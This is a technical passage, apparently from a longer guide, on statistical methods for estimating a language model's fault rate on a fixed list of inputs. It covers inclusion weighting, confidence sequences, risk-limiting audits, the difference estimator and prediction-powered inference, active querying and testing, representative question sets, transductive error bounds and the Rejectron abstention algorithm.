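The weights have to match how the software draws the sample. Suppose it draws two of three letters in sequence, with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on the first draw, and then rescales the chances of the remaining two. The letter with the 1/2 chance has an inclusion probability of 5/6, because one time in six the software picks the other two. Doubling its first-draw chance would wrongly give 1. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling with replacement, and they warn that improvised versions without replacement can produce invalid intervals. Shekhar and colleagues sample without replacement, but weight each observation by its probability on that particular draw, given the earlier draws.

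If some letters have no chance of being selected, weighting can't correct for their absence. Suppose the firm leaves out 500 letters in a language its staff can't read, and estimates a 2% fault rate for the other 9,500. That is 190 faulty letters, but the 500 could contain anywhere from 0 to 500 more, so the rate for the whole list could be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.9% before sampling error. Letters that crash the system or that the grader can't judge have the same effect if the firm drops them from the results. The firm can count all the missing letters as faulty to get an upper limit, or it can give every letter at least a small chance of selection. Wu and colleagues do the latter by mixing in uniform selection with a default weight of 5%, so each question's chance on any draw is at least a twentieth of what it would be under uniform sampling.

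A hand-picked sample has no known selection probabilities to divide by, so these formulas give no valid standard error, however large the sample. The firm can still use an engineer's hunches. Election auditors do something similar when they deliberately include certain batches of ballots and account for them separately, which *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* calls "targeted" auditing. Suppose the engineer picks 200 worrying letters and the firm runs all of them, finding 30 faults. It then draws 980 of the other 9,800 at random and finds 17. The hand-picked letters were certain to be run, so each counts once, while each randomly drawn letter counts ten times. The estimate is 30 + 170 = 200 faulty letters, and the engineer's choices do not bias it.

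### Stopping early

All the intervals so far assume that the firm doesn't use the results to decide how many letters to sample. In practice, people look at results as they come in and stop when the results seem clear enough. If the firm checks its interval after every 100 letters and stops as soon as the whole interval is below 5%, a lucky run of good answers can end the test before later letters offset it.

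An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at any one sample size. If someone recomputes the interval as the sample grows, the chance that at least one interval misses is higher, about 19% for ten equally spaced checks of a roughly normal estimate.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. The evaluator can look after each letter and stop for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct one as follows:

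1. Before the test, give every possible number M of faulty letters a starting weight. The weights must add up to 1.
2. After each letter, update the weights by Bayes' rule, so that values of M which made the result more likely gain weight.
3. For each M, divide its starting weight by its current weight.
4. Discard every M for which this ratio has reached 20.

For the true value of M, the ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next letter equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the true M has at least a 95% chance of never being ruled out during the test. This guarantee holds even if the starting weights are a poor forecast, as long as the firm chooses them before seeing any results. The weights affect only the width of the intervals.

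The freedom to stop at any time makes the bound looser, by an amount that depends on the starting weights. The table shows the largest number of faulty letters still possible after a clean sample from the list of 10,000, for a fixed sample size and for two confidence sequences. One sequence starts with equal weights for every M, and the other with weights that favour low fault rates, with an average rate of about 0.1%.

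| Letters run, no faults | Sample size fixed in advance | Equal starting weights | Weights favouring low rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 93 | 34 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 16 | 6 |

A firm with good reason to expect few faults gives up very little, and if its expectation is wrong, the intervals are wider but still valid. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend equal weights for someone with no idea of the answer. These are still adequate for a coarse decision, such as whether the list rate is below 5%. If faults turn up at a steady 2%, a firm using the sequence with equal weights can tell that the rate is below 5% after roughly 600 letters.

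### Election audits

Election officials already use this kind of sequential sampling. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they draw paper ballots at random and check them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count if the reported outcome is wrong. MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* warns that people often mistake it for the chance that the reported outcome is wrong. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, and seven states required them by August 2026. Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, on a race with about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026).

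Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, show how to run such an audit with confidence sequences. For each rival, they score a ballot 1 if it is for the reported winner, 0 if it is for that rival and 1/2 otherwise. The winner beat that rival if the average over all ballots is above 1/2, so the audit can stop once the lower confidence limit on this average is above 1/2 for every rival. When they tested this on recorded results from Canada's 2019 election, about 160 ballots were enough in the riding of Waterloo, which had 63,708 votes. Close races need far more ballots. Similarly, a firm with a 5% limit will need many more runs if the list rate is 4.8% than if it is 2%.

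The firm can use the same method for its letters, testing the claim that fewer than 500 are faulty instead of the claim that the reported winner won. If the claim is false, the firm has at most a 5% chance of accepting it before running the whole list. Otherwise, it runs the whole list and finds that the claim is false. The firm can also stop sampling at any point and run everything without increasing this risk.

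But people reading paper ballots in an election audit rarely make mistakes, while a model grading letters may make systematic ones. A confidence sequence covers only the error from letters not run. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, as in the earlier examples, the confidence sequence will narrow around the wrong value as the firm runs more letters.

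## Using predictions to get by with fewer runs

When the firm runs a random 1,000 of its 10,000 letters, it makes no use of the other 9,000. An outcome predictor can score all 10,000 with little compute, and its guesses carry some information about the list rate even if many are wrong. The firm can use these guesses to get a more precise estimate from the same number of runs, as long as it measures the predictor's mistakes and corrects for them.

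### The difference estimator

Let ŷ_i be the predictor's guess for letter i, either a verdict (0 or 1) or a probability of a fault. The error of the guess is y_i − ŷ_i. Adding and subtracting the guesses in the definition of the list rate gives

θ = (average guess over the list) + (average error over the list)

This holds for any guesses, good or bad. The firm knows the average guess exactly, because it has a guess for every letter. It estimates the average error by running a simple random sample of n letters:

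estimate = (1/N) × (sum of ŷ_i over all letters) + (1/n) × (sum of y_i − ŷ_i over the letters run)

Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*. *Model-assisted survey sampling with Bayesian optimization* (2024) gives a more general form for unequal inclusion probabilities, with Horvitz–Thompson weights on the errors.

Suppose the predictor flags 500 letters, including 180 of the 200 faulty ones. The average guess is 5%, far above the true 2%. A random sample of 1,000 letters contains about 32 false alarms, each with an error of −1, and about 2 missed faults, each with an error of +1. The average error is −30/1,000, or −3%, and the estimate is 5% − 3% = 2%.

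The estimate is unbiased however bad the predictor is, because over repeated random samples, the predictor's average error in the sample equals its average error on the whole list. If a predictor labels every answer faulty, the average guess is 100%, the correction averages −98%, and the estimate is the same as it would be without a predictor.

The standard error is

√(1 − n/N) × S_e/√n

where S_e is the standard deviation of the errors over the whole list. Only the spread of the errors matters, so a predictor that is 3 points too high on every letter does no harm. But the predictor in the example makes things worse. Its 320 false alarms add more variation than its 180 correct flags remove, and the standard error rises from 0.42 percentage points to 0.55. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) therefore advises using the difference estimator only when the predictions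 are likely to be reasonably good.

The firm can reduce this risk by giving the guesses a weight λ:

estimate = (fault rate in the sample) + λ × (average guess over the list − average guess in the sample)

This is the difference estimator when λ = 1, and it doesn't use the predictor when λ = 0. The best weight is the covariance of verdicts and guesses divided by the variance of the guesses, about 0.36 in the example. Using it multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ² compared with λ = 0, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and guesses. The table shows standard errors in percentage points for 1,000 runs, and how many runs a simple random sample would need to match the best weight.

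| Predictor | Full weight | Best weight | Runs needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1,000 |
| Flags 500 letters, 180 of them faulty | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1,390 |
| Flags 200 letters, 100 of them faulty | 0.42 | 0.37 | 1,280 |
| Flags 200 letters, 180 of them faulty | 0.19 | 0.18 | 3,650 |

The predictor that flags 200 letters and gets half of them right has exactly the right average, yet it saves only 280 runs. A predictor saves many runs only if it guesses individual letters correctly, which is hard when faults are rare. Arawjo, who uses the same kind of estimator to correct a model grader with human labels, suggests as a rule of thumb that ρ² should be at least 0.4, and calls a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. The three predictors here have ρ² values of 0.31, 0.24 and 0.81.

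The standard error can be misleading when the predictor is very good. If the predictor is wrong about only 10 letters, there is a 35% chance that the sample will miss all of them, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero. The exact limit for a clean sample of 1,000 still applies, so the predictor could be wrong about as many as 28 letters on the list.

### Where the guesses come from

All this assumes that the guesses don't depend on which letters are in the sample. If the firm trains its predictor on the same graded answers that it uses for the correction, the predictor may memorise them. Its errors on those letters, and therefore the correction, would then be zero, and its mistakes on the other 9,000 would remain in the estimate.

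The usual solution is to split the sample into, say, five parts and compute each part's errors with a predictor trained on the other four. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, adds that survey statisticians have long fitted simple models to the sample itself, which is acceptable in large samples. But the exact guarantee no longer holds. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes that the variance then has no exact formula. Choosing the weight λ from the sample also introduces a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

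The firm should also score the whole list with one version of the predictor. Mozer warns that providers often update their models without notice. If an update comes after the firm scores the sampled letters but before it scores the rest, the predictor's errors on the sample no longer represent its errors on the list.

### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers call this method *prediction-powered inference*, a name that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining many predictions with a few trusted labels. Mozer shows that its estimator for an average is algebraically identical to the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. The weighted version, PPI++, corresponds to another survey method, the generalised regression estimator.

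The formulas are the same, but prediction-powered inference normally targets a superpopulation average instead of the list rate. For the best predictor in the table, at full weight, the standard error is 0.19 points if the letters are the whole deployment. If they stand in for future letters from the same source, the firm also has to include the 0.14-point error that would remain after running every letter, which raises the standard error to √(0.19² + 0.14²), or about 0.24 points. No predictor can bring this below 0.14 points, because the remaining error comes from the limited number of letters on the list.

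Mozer also describes an easy mistake when comparing groups, which is to use a single correction for all of them. Suppose a predictor gives every letter a 2% chance of a fault. Its average error on the list is zero, so the correction leaves the predictions unchanged. The firm then concludes that the fault rate is 2% for both complaints and simple letters, when the true rates are 11% and 1%. Grading more letters doesn't help unless the firm computes a separate correction for each group. Comparing two models also requires separate corrections, since a predictor may be accurate for one and underestimate the fault rate of the other.

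In practice the gain from PPI++ is often small. Xu and Sun (*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, 2026) attribute this partly to predictors that are good on some inputs and misleading on others. In their example, the guesses rise with the true values on half of the inputs and fall as the true values rise on the other half, so the overall correlation and the best weight are both zero. Using the guesses only on the first half removes up to about 16% of the variance. The estimate stays unbiased because they apply the same filter to the sample and to the full set. The firm could similarly use the predictor only on simple letters if its guesses about complaints are worthless.

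### Factorized Active Querying

Wu and colleagues' method, *Factorized Active Querying*, estimates a new model's accuracy on a fixed bank of N questions. It gets its predictions from earlier models' results on the same questions and uses those predictions to choose which question to run next. The accuracy is the mean of z_j over the bank, where z_j is 1 if the new model gets question j right and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is one minus the accuracy.

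The historical data form a table with a row for each earlier model and a column for each question, in which many entries may be missing. Wu and colleagues fit a *factor model* to it. This gives each model i a short list of numbers u_i and each question j a list v_j of the same length, and sets

probability that model i gets question j right = σ(u_i · v_j)

where u_i · v_j is the sum of the products of matching entries, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts it to a probability. With two entries that happened to represent coding and law, a model with u = (2, −1) would have an 88% chance on a pure coding question, v = (1, 0), and a 27% chance on a pure law question, v = (0, 1). In reality the entries have no labels. The fitting procedure finds whichever numbers best reproduce the past results, using 8 to 64 entries.

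The evaluator then keeps the question numbers fixed and tests the new model as follows:

1. Start with the average u of the earlier models, along with a measure of how much they varied.
2. Use the current u to predict the chance p̂_j of a correct answer to every question.
3. Give each question a probability q(j) of being next, and draw one at random.
4. Run the model on that question and grade the answer.
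5. Update u and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Early in the test, the method gives a higher selection probability q(j) to questions whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about the model's overall accuracy. Later it favours questions with unpredictable outcomes, in proportion to √(p̂_j(1 − p̂_j)), which would minimise the variance if the predicted probabilities were correct. It also keeps the selection probabilities more even at the start, when u is still a poor guess, and mixes in some uniform selection throughout.

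Each round produces its own estimate of the accuracy:

φ = (average of p̂_j over the bank) + (z_j − p̂_j) / (N × q(j))

The second term is the correction from the difference estimator, weighted by the inverse of the probability of drawing that question. Say the average prediction is 60%, and the method draws a question that had twice the uniform probability of being drawn and a 70% predicted chance of a correct answer. If the model gets it wrong, φ = 0.60 − 0.70/2 = 0.25. If the model gets it right, φ = 0.60 + 0.30/2 = 0.75. A single round gives a very rough estimate, and the final estimate is the average over all rounds.

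Each round's estimate is unbiased because its predictions and probabilities depend only on earlier answers. Averaged over the possible draws, the q(j) in the denominator cancels the probability of drawing question j, which leaves exactly the average error of the predictions. Wu and colleagues prove that the final estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the error divided by its estimated standard error approaches a normal distribution, so the coverage of the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors approaches 95%. This requires the variance per round to stabilize and no single round to dominate. The factor model doesn't have to be right, though a poor one makes the interval wider.

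### How well it worked

Wu and colleagues tested the method on results for about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard. They used two question banks, one with 12,032 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and the other with 9,574 from five other benchmarks. They split the models by release date, using the older half as history and testing the newer half. Each test could use between 2.5% and 25% of the bank, and they repeated it 100 times per model.

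The method's *effective sample size* is the number of uniformly random questions that would give an equally narrow interval. With complete historical data, it was 4 to 5 times that of uniform sampling. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions chosen by the method gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 uniformly random questions would.

The comparison with the other baselines is more informative for anyone who already has past results. These baselines could use each question's average past score as the prediction and sample uncertain questions more often. Wu and colleagues picked the best baseline for each setting after seeing the test results, which favours the baselines, but their own method still had 1.8 to 2.4 times its effective sample size. So roughly half of the fivefold gain seems to require the factor model and the adaptive choice of questions, and simpler methods can achieve the rest.

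Coverage was close to 95%, with a shortfall of less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. Coverage didn't vary systematically with the models' release dates or accuracy. At a budget of 7.5%, the gain in precision was 5.4 times for the quarter of models that the factor model predicted best, and 2.6 times for the quarter it predicted worst.

The method needs a history. It did well with only 12% of the historical table filled in, but with 0.1% filled in its advantage was modest and disappeared at the two largest budgets. With no history for the new benchmark, Wu and colleagues used numbers from similarly worded questions in MMLU-Pro, and the gain was at most 1.32 times. A firm with a fresh backlog that no earlier model has answered is in the same position. A company that runs the same prompts every night and changes models twice a year is much better placed, although tuning the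 method also takes extra runs on other models.

The coverage guarantee is only asymptotic, and the simple bound mentioned earlier, which holds at any sample size, is too wide to be useful, so the evidence that the intervals are reliable at realistic budgets comes mainly from experiments. Sampling with replacement also wastes runs on repeated questions as the budget grows. Even with uniform probabilities, 2,500 draws from 10,000 questions would reach only about 2,200 different ones, and 10,000 draws would still miss more than a third of the bank. An older method goes through the questions in a fixed order and decides at random whether to run each one. In a comparison that used the same factor model, it gave wider intervals at budgets below about 10% of the bank but narrower ones at larger budgets.

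### Active testing

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) assume instead that running the tested model on every input costs little, but checking its answers requires an expensive expert. They want to choose which answers the expert checks.

Checking only the most doubtful answers would overestimate the error rate, so Kossen and colleagues draw inputs at random, with probabilities proportional to the expected loss, meaning how wrong the answer is likely to be. A *surrogate*, a second model that predicts the right answers, supplies this expectation. If the M inputs come from a list of N without replacement, the m-th one gets the weight

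v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q was its probability of selection among the inputs still left. With M = 1,000 letters out of 10,000, a first letter drawn at five times the uniform probability has a weight of about 0.28, and one drawn at half the uniform probability has a weight of about 1.9. The weighted average is unbiased. If M = N, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the exact list rate, an advantage over Factorized Active Querying.

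Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) made this practical for larger models in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. Their surrogate is a language model that has a few labelled examples in its prompt and isn't updated during the test. It can be ten times smaller than the tested model. It can also replace the tested model when choosing inputs, so the tested model only has to run on the chosen ones. On four text-classification tasks with Llama 2 models, the method cut the error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling. For most of the tasks, they measured this error against a separate set of test questions, so the figure applies to using a list to estimate performance on other inputs.

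The method can fail when the labels are wrong. In one experiment on film reviews, a large surrogate did badly at evaluating a large model. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% had incorrect labels, and removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. Both models were probably confident in the correct answers, so the mislabelled reviews had small chances of selection and very large losses. The firm could have the same problem if its grader rejects a good answer to an easy letter, because the estimate would give this unexpected fault a large weight.

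Weak surrogates are less dangerous. On MMLU, a harder test of general knowledge, the gain disappeared in the most difficult setting, but the estimates remained unbiased. A variant that averages the surrogate's predictions without a correction lacks this protection, and it usually did significantly worse with the low-compute surrogates. Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single test by resampling its results. This method worked well in most of their experiments after about 100 labels, but it has no theoretical guarantee.

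*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines active testing with the difference estimator. The method subtracts a weighted prediction from each loss and selects inputs where the remainder is likely to be large. If predicted and true losses vary by similar amounts, a weight of 1 helps when the correlation between the estimate and its correction is above 0.5, and a weight of 0.5 helps when it is above 0.25. The lower weight is therefore safer with an untested predictor. The method gives intervals that are valid in large samples. The paper tests it on numerical prediction and image classification, so its value for language models is still unknown.

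### Small sets of representative questions

A cheaper approach is to choose a small set of questions once and give the same set to every new model. The best-known version is *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), by Polo and colleagues. According to *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which uses an adapted version, the procedure groups questions with similar patterns of right and wrong answers across earlier models into 100 clusters. The question nearest the centre of each cluster becomes its *anchor*, weighted by the cluster's share of the benchmark. A statistical model similar to the factor model above then estimates the new model's abilities from its answers to the 100 anchors.

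*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses the saved text of earlier models' answers, even if those models answered different questions. It includes tests with only one to eight new answers per predicted score.

These methods are attractive for comparing many models with few runs, but as Wu and colleagues point out, almost none of them has a guarantee that holds without assumptions about how models behave. Questions other than the anchors have no chance of being selected, so the procedure doesn't measure how well an anchor represents its cluster.

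Anchors are also too coarse for rare faults. With 100 equally weighted anchors, the estimate can only move in steps of one percentage point, so an estimated fault rate of 2% depends on two answers. A firm that wants to keep the clusters can draw two or more letters at random from each. This is stratified sampling, which gives an unbiased estimate and a standard error.

### When the new model fails in a new way

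All the methods that use earlier results have the most trouble with faults that no earlier model had. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 letters contain a date format that every earlier model handled correctly and the new one misreads. These letters add one percentage point to the list rate, but the methods would predict a high probability that the new model handles them correctly.

A uniform random sample of 1,000 letters will contain about 10 of them. The difference estimator then corrects the predictions, and the firm loses only some precision.

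Factorized Active Querying could do much worse. If the predictions make these letters look completely safe, each could have the lowest probability the method allows, which by default is a twentieth of the uniform probability. In 1,000 draws, the method would select a letter from the group 0.5 times on average, with a 61% chance of missing the group entirely. If it missed the group, the estimate would be about one percentage point too low, and the interval wouldn't reflect the error. If it did draw one of these letters, that single fault would raise the estimate by about two points. The estimate is still unbiased, because the large overestimates balance the more common underestimates, but that is of little help to a firm that runs the test once. The theorem still holds, but it describes what happens as the number of draws grows, and 1,000 is too few here.

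Updating the model's numbers after a surprise wouldn't help much. The question numbers come from earlier results, in which these 100 letters looked just like thousands of other easy ones, so the update would lower the predictions for all the easy letters, not just these 100.

Anchors could do even worse. If every earlier model succeeded on 5,000 letters, including these 100, all 5,000 have identical records and end up in the same cluster, with one anchor. That anchor has about a 98% chance of being a letter the new model handles well, in which case the test misses the whole group of faults. Repeating the test doesn't help, because it uses the same anchor every time.

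How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Wu and colleagues removed 131 fine-tuned models of the Qwen2.5 family from the history and tested 321 newer models from that family. The gain over uniform sampling was still 2.5 to 3.6 times, with coverage within 0.6 points of the target. This is good evidence that similar benchmark questions are difficult for different model families, but weaker evidence about rare faults, because a new fault that affects 1% of the questions would barely change these accuracy figures.

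A firm that mainly wants to catch new faults should therefore make more of its selection uniform. A uniform share of 25% cuts the chance of missing all 100 letters from 61% to about 8%, and a share of 50% cuts it to below 1%, but the firm gives up some of the gain in precision. It could also split the budget, running 500 letters chosen uniformly at random and using predictions to choose the rest. The uniform half would contain about five of the misread dates.

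## Predicting results for inputs that were never run

The difference estimator can use poor predictions because a random sample corrects their average error. But the correction doesn't show which predictions are wrong. If the firm has run 1,000 of its 10,000 letters and wants to know which of the other 9,000 will get faulty answers, it has to rely on the outcome predictor's prediction for each letter.

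In transductive learning terms, the letters are the points and the tested model's results are their labels. The firm knows the labels only for the letters it has run and guesses the rest. Learning theory gives limits on how many of these guesses can be wrong, but the limits depend heavily on how the firm chose the letters it ran.

### If the firm drew the letters at random

Derbeko and colleagues set out Vapnik's version of the problem in three steps:

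1. The learner receives a fixed set of m + u points, which may be arbitrary.
2. The learner draws m of the points uniformly at random and sees their labels.
3. Using those labels and the full set of points, the learner labels the other u points. Only errors on these u points count.

Vapnik originally assumed that the points came from a random source, but Derbeko and colleagues drop that assumption. The split, however, must be random. If the firm runs its 1,000 oldest letters, or the 1,000 an engineer finds most interesting, the limits in this part of the section don't apply.

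The simplest limit covers a predictor that the firm fixed before drawing the sample. El-Yaniv and Pechyony show that the chance of its error rate on the unrun letters exceeding its error rate on the run letters by ε or more is at most about

exp(−2ε² × mu/(m + u))

With 1,000 letters run and 9,000 left, mu/(m + u) is 900, and the chance drops to 5% at ε = 4.1 percentage points. A predictor that is wrong on 2% of the letters that were run is therefore, with 95% confidence, wrong on at most 6.1% of the rest. If the firm runs 5,000 letters, the margin shrinks to 2.4 points. If it runs 9,900, the margin grows to about 12 points, but this is only about 12 letters because just 100 remain.

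The formula is convenient but loose. For a predictor with 20 errors in 1,000 letters, the exact hypergeometric calculation gives an upper limit of about 300 errors on the whole list. That leaves about 280 among the 9,000 unrun letters, or 3.1%, compared with 6.1% from the formula. Vapnik's own limits use the exact calculation. Derbeko and colleagues describe them as rather tight, but hard to interpret and impractical without a computer.

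Even 3.1% is not very useful when only 2% of the answers are faulty, because a predictor that flags nothing has an error rate of 2%. The same reasoning works for any yes-or-no property of the letters, so the firm can count only the faults that the predictor misses. If it misses none among the 1,000 letters that were run, the earlier limit of 28 for a clean sample applies.

The simple limit fails if the firm trains the predictor on the letters it has run. El-Yaniv and Pechyony's main result covers this case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

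error on unrun letters ≤ margin error on run letters + R/γ + c₀Q√min(m, u) + √((SQ/2) ln(1/δ))

The terms have the following meanings:

- The predictor gives each letter a score, and the sign of the score is its verdict. The *margin error* counts every wrong verdict as an error, and a correct verdict as a partial error if its score is closer to zero than γ, a threshold fixed in advance.
- R is the *transductive Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how flexible the training method is. To calculate it, one assigns +1, −1 or 0 to each letter at random and finds how well the best set of scores the method could produce matches this noise. If a method can match almost any noise, its success on the run letters is weak evidence.
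- Q is 1/m + 1/u, c₀ is about 5.05, and S is close to 1 for large samples. The terms that contain them allow for an unlucky split.

With 1,000 letters run and 9,000 left, the last two terms come to about 22 percentage points, before adding anything for R. If the firm instead trains the predictor on 500 of the run letters and checks it on the other 500, it can use the simple limit, with a margin of 5.6 points.

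Knowing the inputs in advance does have one advantage in the theory. The firm can read all 10,000 letters before deciding which predictors to consider, whereas it would otherwise have to decide before seeing them. Derbeko and colleagues suggest clustering all the points first, then using the labelled ones to choose a verdict for each cluster. With ten clusters there are only 1,024 possible predictors. Applying the simple limit to all of them at once gives a margin of 7.4 points, and the firm can use all 1,000 letters it has run for both training and checking.

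These limits can also apply when the list is used to represent future inputs. Vapnik proved that a limit of this type still holds if the labelled and unlabelled points are independent draws from the same source. A firm that graded 1,000 letters this month could use the 4.1-point margin for next month's 9,000, but only if the source doesn't change.

### If the firm could not choose at random

Sometimes a random split is impossible. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the example of an online platform that can label public messages but, for privacy reasons, not private ones. A predictor trained on the public messages must then handle private messages, which may be very different.

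Goldwasser and colleagues allow the unlabelled inputs to be arbitrary, and they explain why no predictor can then guarantee a low error rate if it must give a verdict on every input. An input may be so unlike the labelled ones that they give no information about it. An adversary who finds even one error can also submit the same input repeatedly. For example, a predictor that is right about 9,999 of 10,000 possible letters has a 100% error rate on a pile of 10,000 copies of the remaining letter.

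The predictor therefore has to be able to *abstain*, or decline to give a verdict on some inputs. It also has to look at the unlabelled inputs together, because a repeated letter may seem normal until someone notices how many copies there are. The same problem can arise without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues mention lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could look suspicious only as a group.

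They illustrate the method with an unknown interval on a line. Suppose the model fails on letters whose length falls within one unbroken range, and the firm doesn't know where the range begins or ends. The firm has run the model on letters of 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 words, and it failed only on those of 400 and 500 words. The range must start between 300 and 400 words and end between 500 and 600. If the predictor abstains in those two gaps, it makes no errors on the other letters, however many there are.

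If all six answers were good, the failing range could still lie in any gap between the tested lengths, or beyond either end. The firm can count the unrun letters in each of these regions, abstain on every region with more than, say, 20, and predict good answers everywhere else. Since the failing range lies entirely within one region, the firm makes at most 20 errors. This method works only because the firm knows the lengths of the unrun letters.

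### Rejectron

*Rejectron* is Goldwasser and colleagues' general algorithm for this problem. It requires a class of possible rules, such as "the model fails on letters of between a and b words", and assumes that one rule in the class is exactly right. With n labelled inputs and n unlabelled ones, it works as follows:

1. Find a rule h in the class that fits the labelled inputs.
2. Search the class for another rule c that agrees with h on the labelled inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining unlabelled inputs as possible.
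3. If the two rules disagree on more than a share ε of the unlabelled inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h for the inputs that remain.

In step 2, the algorithm scores each candidate by counting its disagreements with h on unlabelled inputs and subtracting n + 1 times the number of its disagreements on labelled ones. Even one disagreement on a labelled input lowers the score by more than disagreements on all the unlabelled inputs could raise it. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the unlabelled inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

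When the algorithm stops, h is wrong about at most a share ε of the unlabelled inputs. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on every labelled input. If h were wrong about more than a share ε of the unlabelled inputs, the true rule would be a candidate with enough disagreements for the algorithm to continue.

The algorithm also has to avoid abstaining on everything. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine an adversary who takes n inputs from the same source as the labelled ones and replaces as many as they like, with full knowledge of h. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the resulting inputs that Rejectron accepts and gets wrong is at most ε*, and so is the share of the original n inputs that fall in the region where it abstains:

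ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. With n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, ε* is 7.6% for intervals and about 17% for a class with d = 10. Once d exceeds about 350, the limit is over 100% and therefore useless.

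Ignoring logarithms, this error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). When labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same source, standard learning theory gives d/n. Halving the limit on the error therefore takes four times as many labelled inputs instead of twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can beat √(d/n) by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. In the version with an adversary, the algorithm needs large numbers of both labelled and unlabelled inputs.

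Rejectron has no fixed limit on how much of the actual list it may reject. If an adversary changed 40% of the inputs, Rejectron could abstain on all of those plus a further share of up to ε*. If the inputs were entirely unlike the labelled ones, it might have to abstain on all of them.

In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler variant of Rejectron on images of handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters, then prepared two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lowercase letters. The other half was capitals in one set and, in the other, 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified image for each letter, with a single pixel slightly changed in each copy. They ran the variant for one round, and it didn't use labels to decide where to abstain. They trained a second classifier to distinguish training images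 from test images and abstained on those that were clearly test images. With a suitable threshold, this gave few errors on the accepted images and few abstentions on ordinary ones.

They compared it with SelectiveNet, a method that decides whether to abstain on each image separately. SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.8% on the capitals but 77% on the repeated mistakes. This supports the claim that abstention should depend on the whole batch. However, thousands of near-copies of eight images are easy to detect as a group, so the experiment is only weak evidence about subtler changes in a firm's post.

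### How well this fits a language model

Rejectron's main assumption is that a simple class contains the exact rule for when the tested model fails. This is doubtful for language models, and nobody knows such a class. The model may misread a date in one letter and handle almost the same date correctly in another. A class large enough to describe this behaviour could easily have a VC dimension in the thousands, so 10,000 letters would give no guarantee.

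Goldwasser and colleagues also consider the case where no rule in the class is exactly right, but one is wrong on at most a share η of both the labelled and unlabelled inputs. No algorithm can then guarantee that the error rate on the unlabelled inputs and the abstention rate on ordinary inputs are both below √(η/8). For the backlog, a rule that never predicts a fault is wrong on 2% of inputs. If the class contains no better rule, η is 2% and the bound is 5%, which is two and a half times the fault rate that the firm wants to investigate.

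A language model's answers are random, which adds to the difficulty because it makes the labels random too. Rejectron can work with random labels under some conditions, but the number of extra labelled examples in the proof grows with the square of n.

Abstentions can also hide the results that the firm most needs. Suppose it has run only simple letters, and the predictor abstains on all 1,000 complaints. The 9,000 accepted letters contain 90 faults, a rate of 1%, and the complaints contain the other 110. If the firm reports only the 1%, it will badly mislead anyone who cares about complaints. Without further runs, it can say only that the fault rate for the whole list is between 0.9% and 10.9%.

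Goldwasser and colleagues similarly warn that a classifier trained mostly on one group of people may abstain much more often on another. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied data instead of relying on abstention. A firm that is allowed to run the letters can simply use the abstentions as a list of letters to run next, and after running all 1,000 complaints it would have found the 110 faults. On the platform with private messages, nobody is allowed to label the missing cases, so the uncertainty remains.

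### Predicting a language model's success on each input

The way to predict a model's outcomes that takes the least compute is to ask the model whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The experiment excluded hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the task before giving its estimate.

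A firm could correct a constant overestimate with a few graded answers, but the errors are often less consistent than that. *RPRA* (2026) asked models to predict the score that another model would give their answers. Accuracy varied greatly between datasets. Reasoning models were often better, while smaller models typically did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. One remedy it tried was giving each model a "report card" with its most common score on each dataset.

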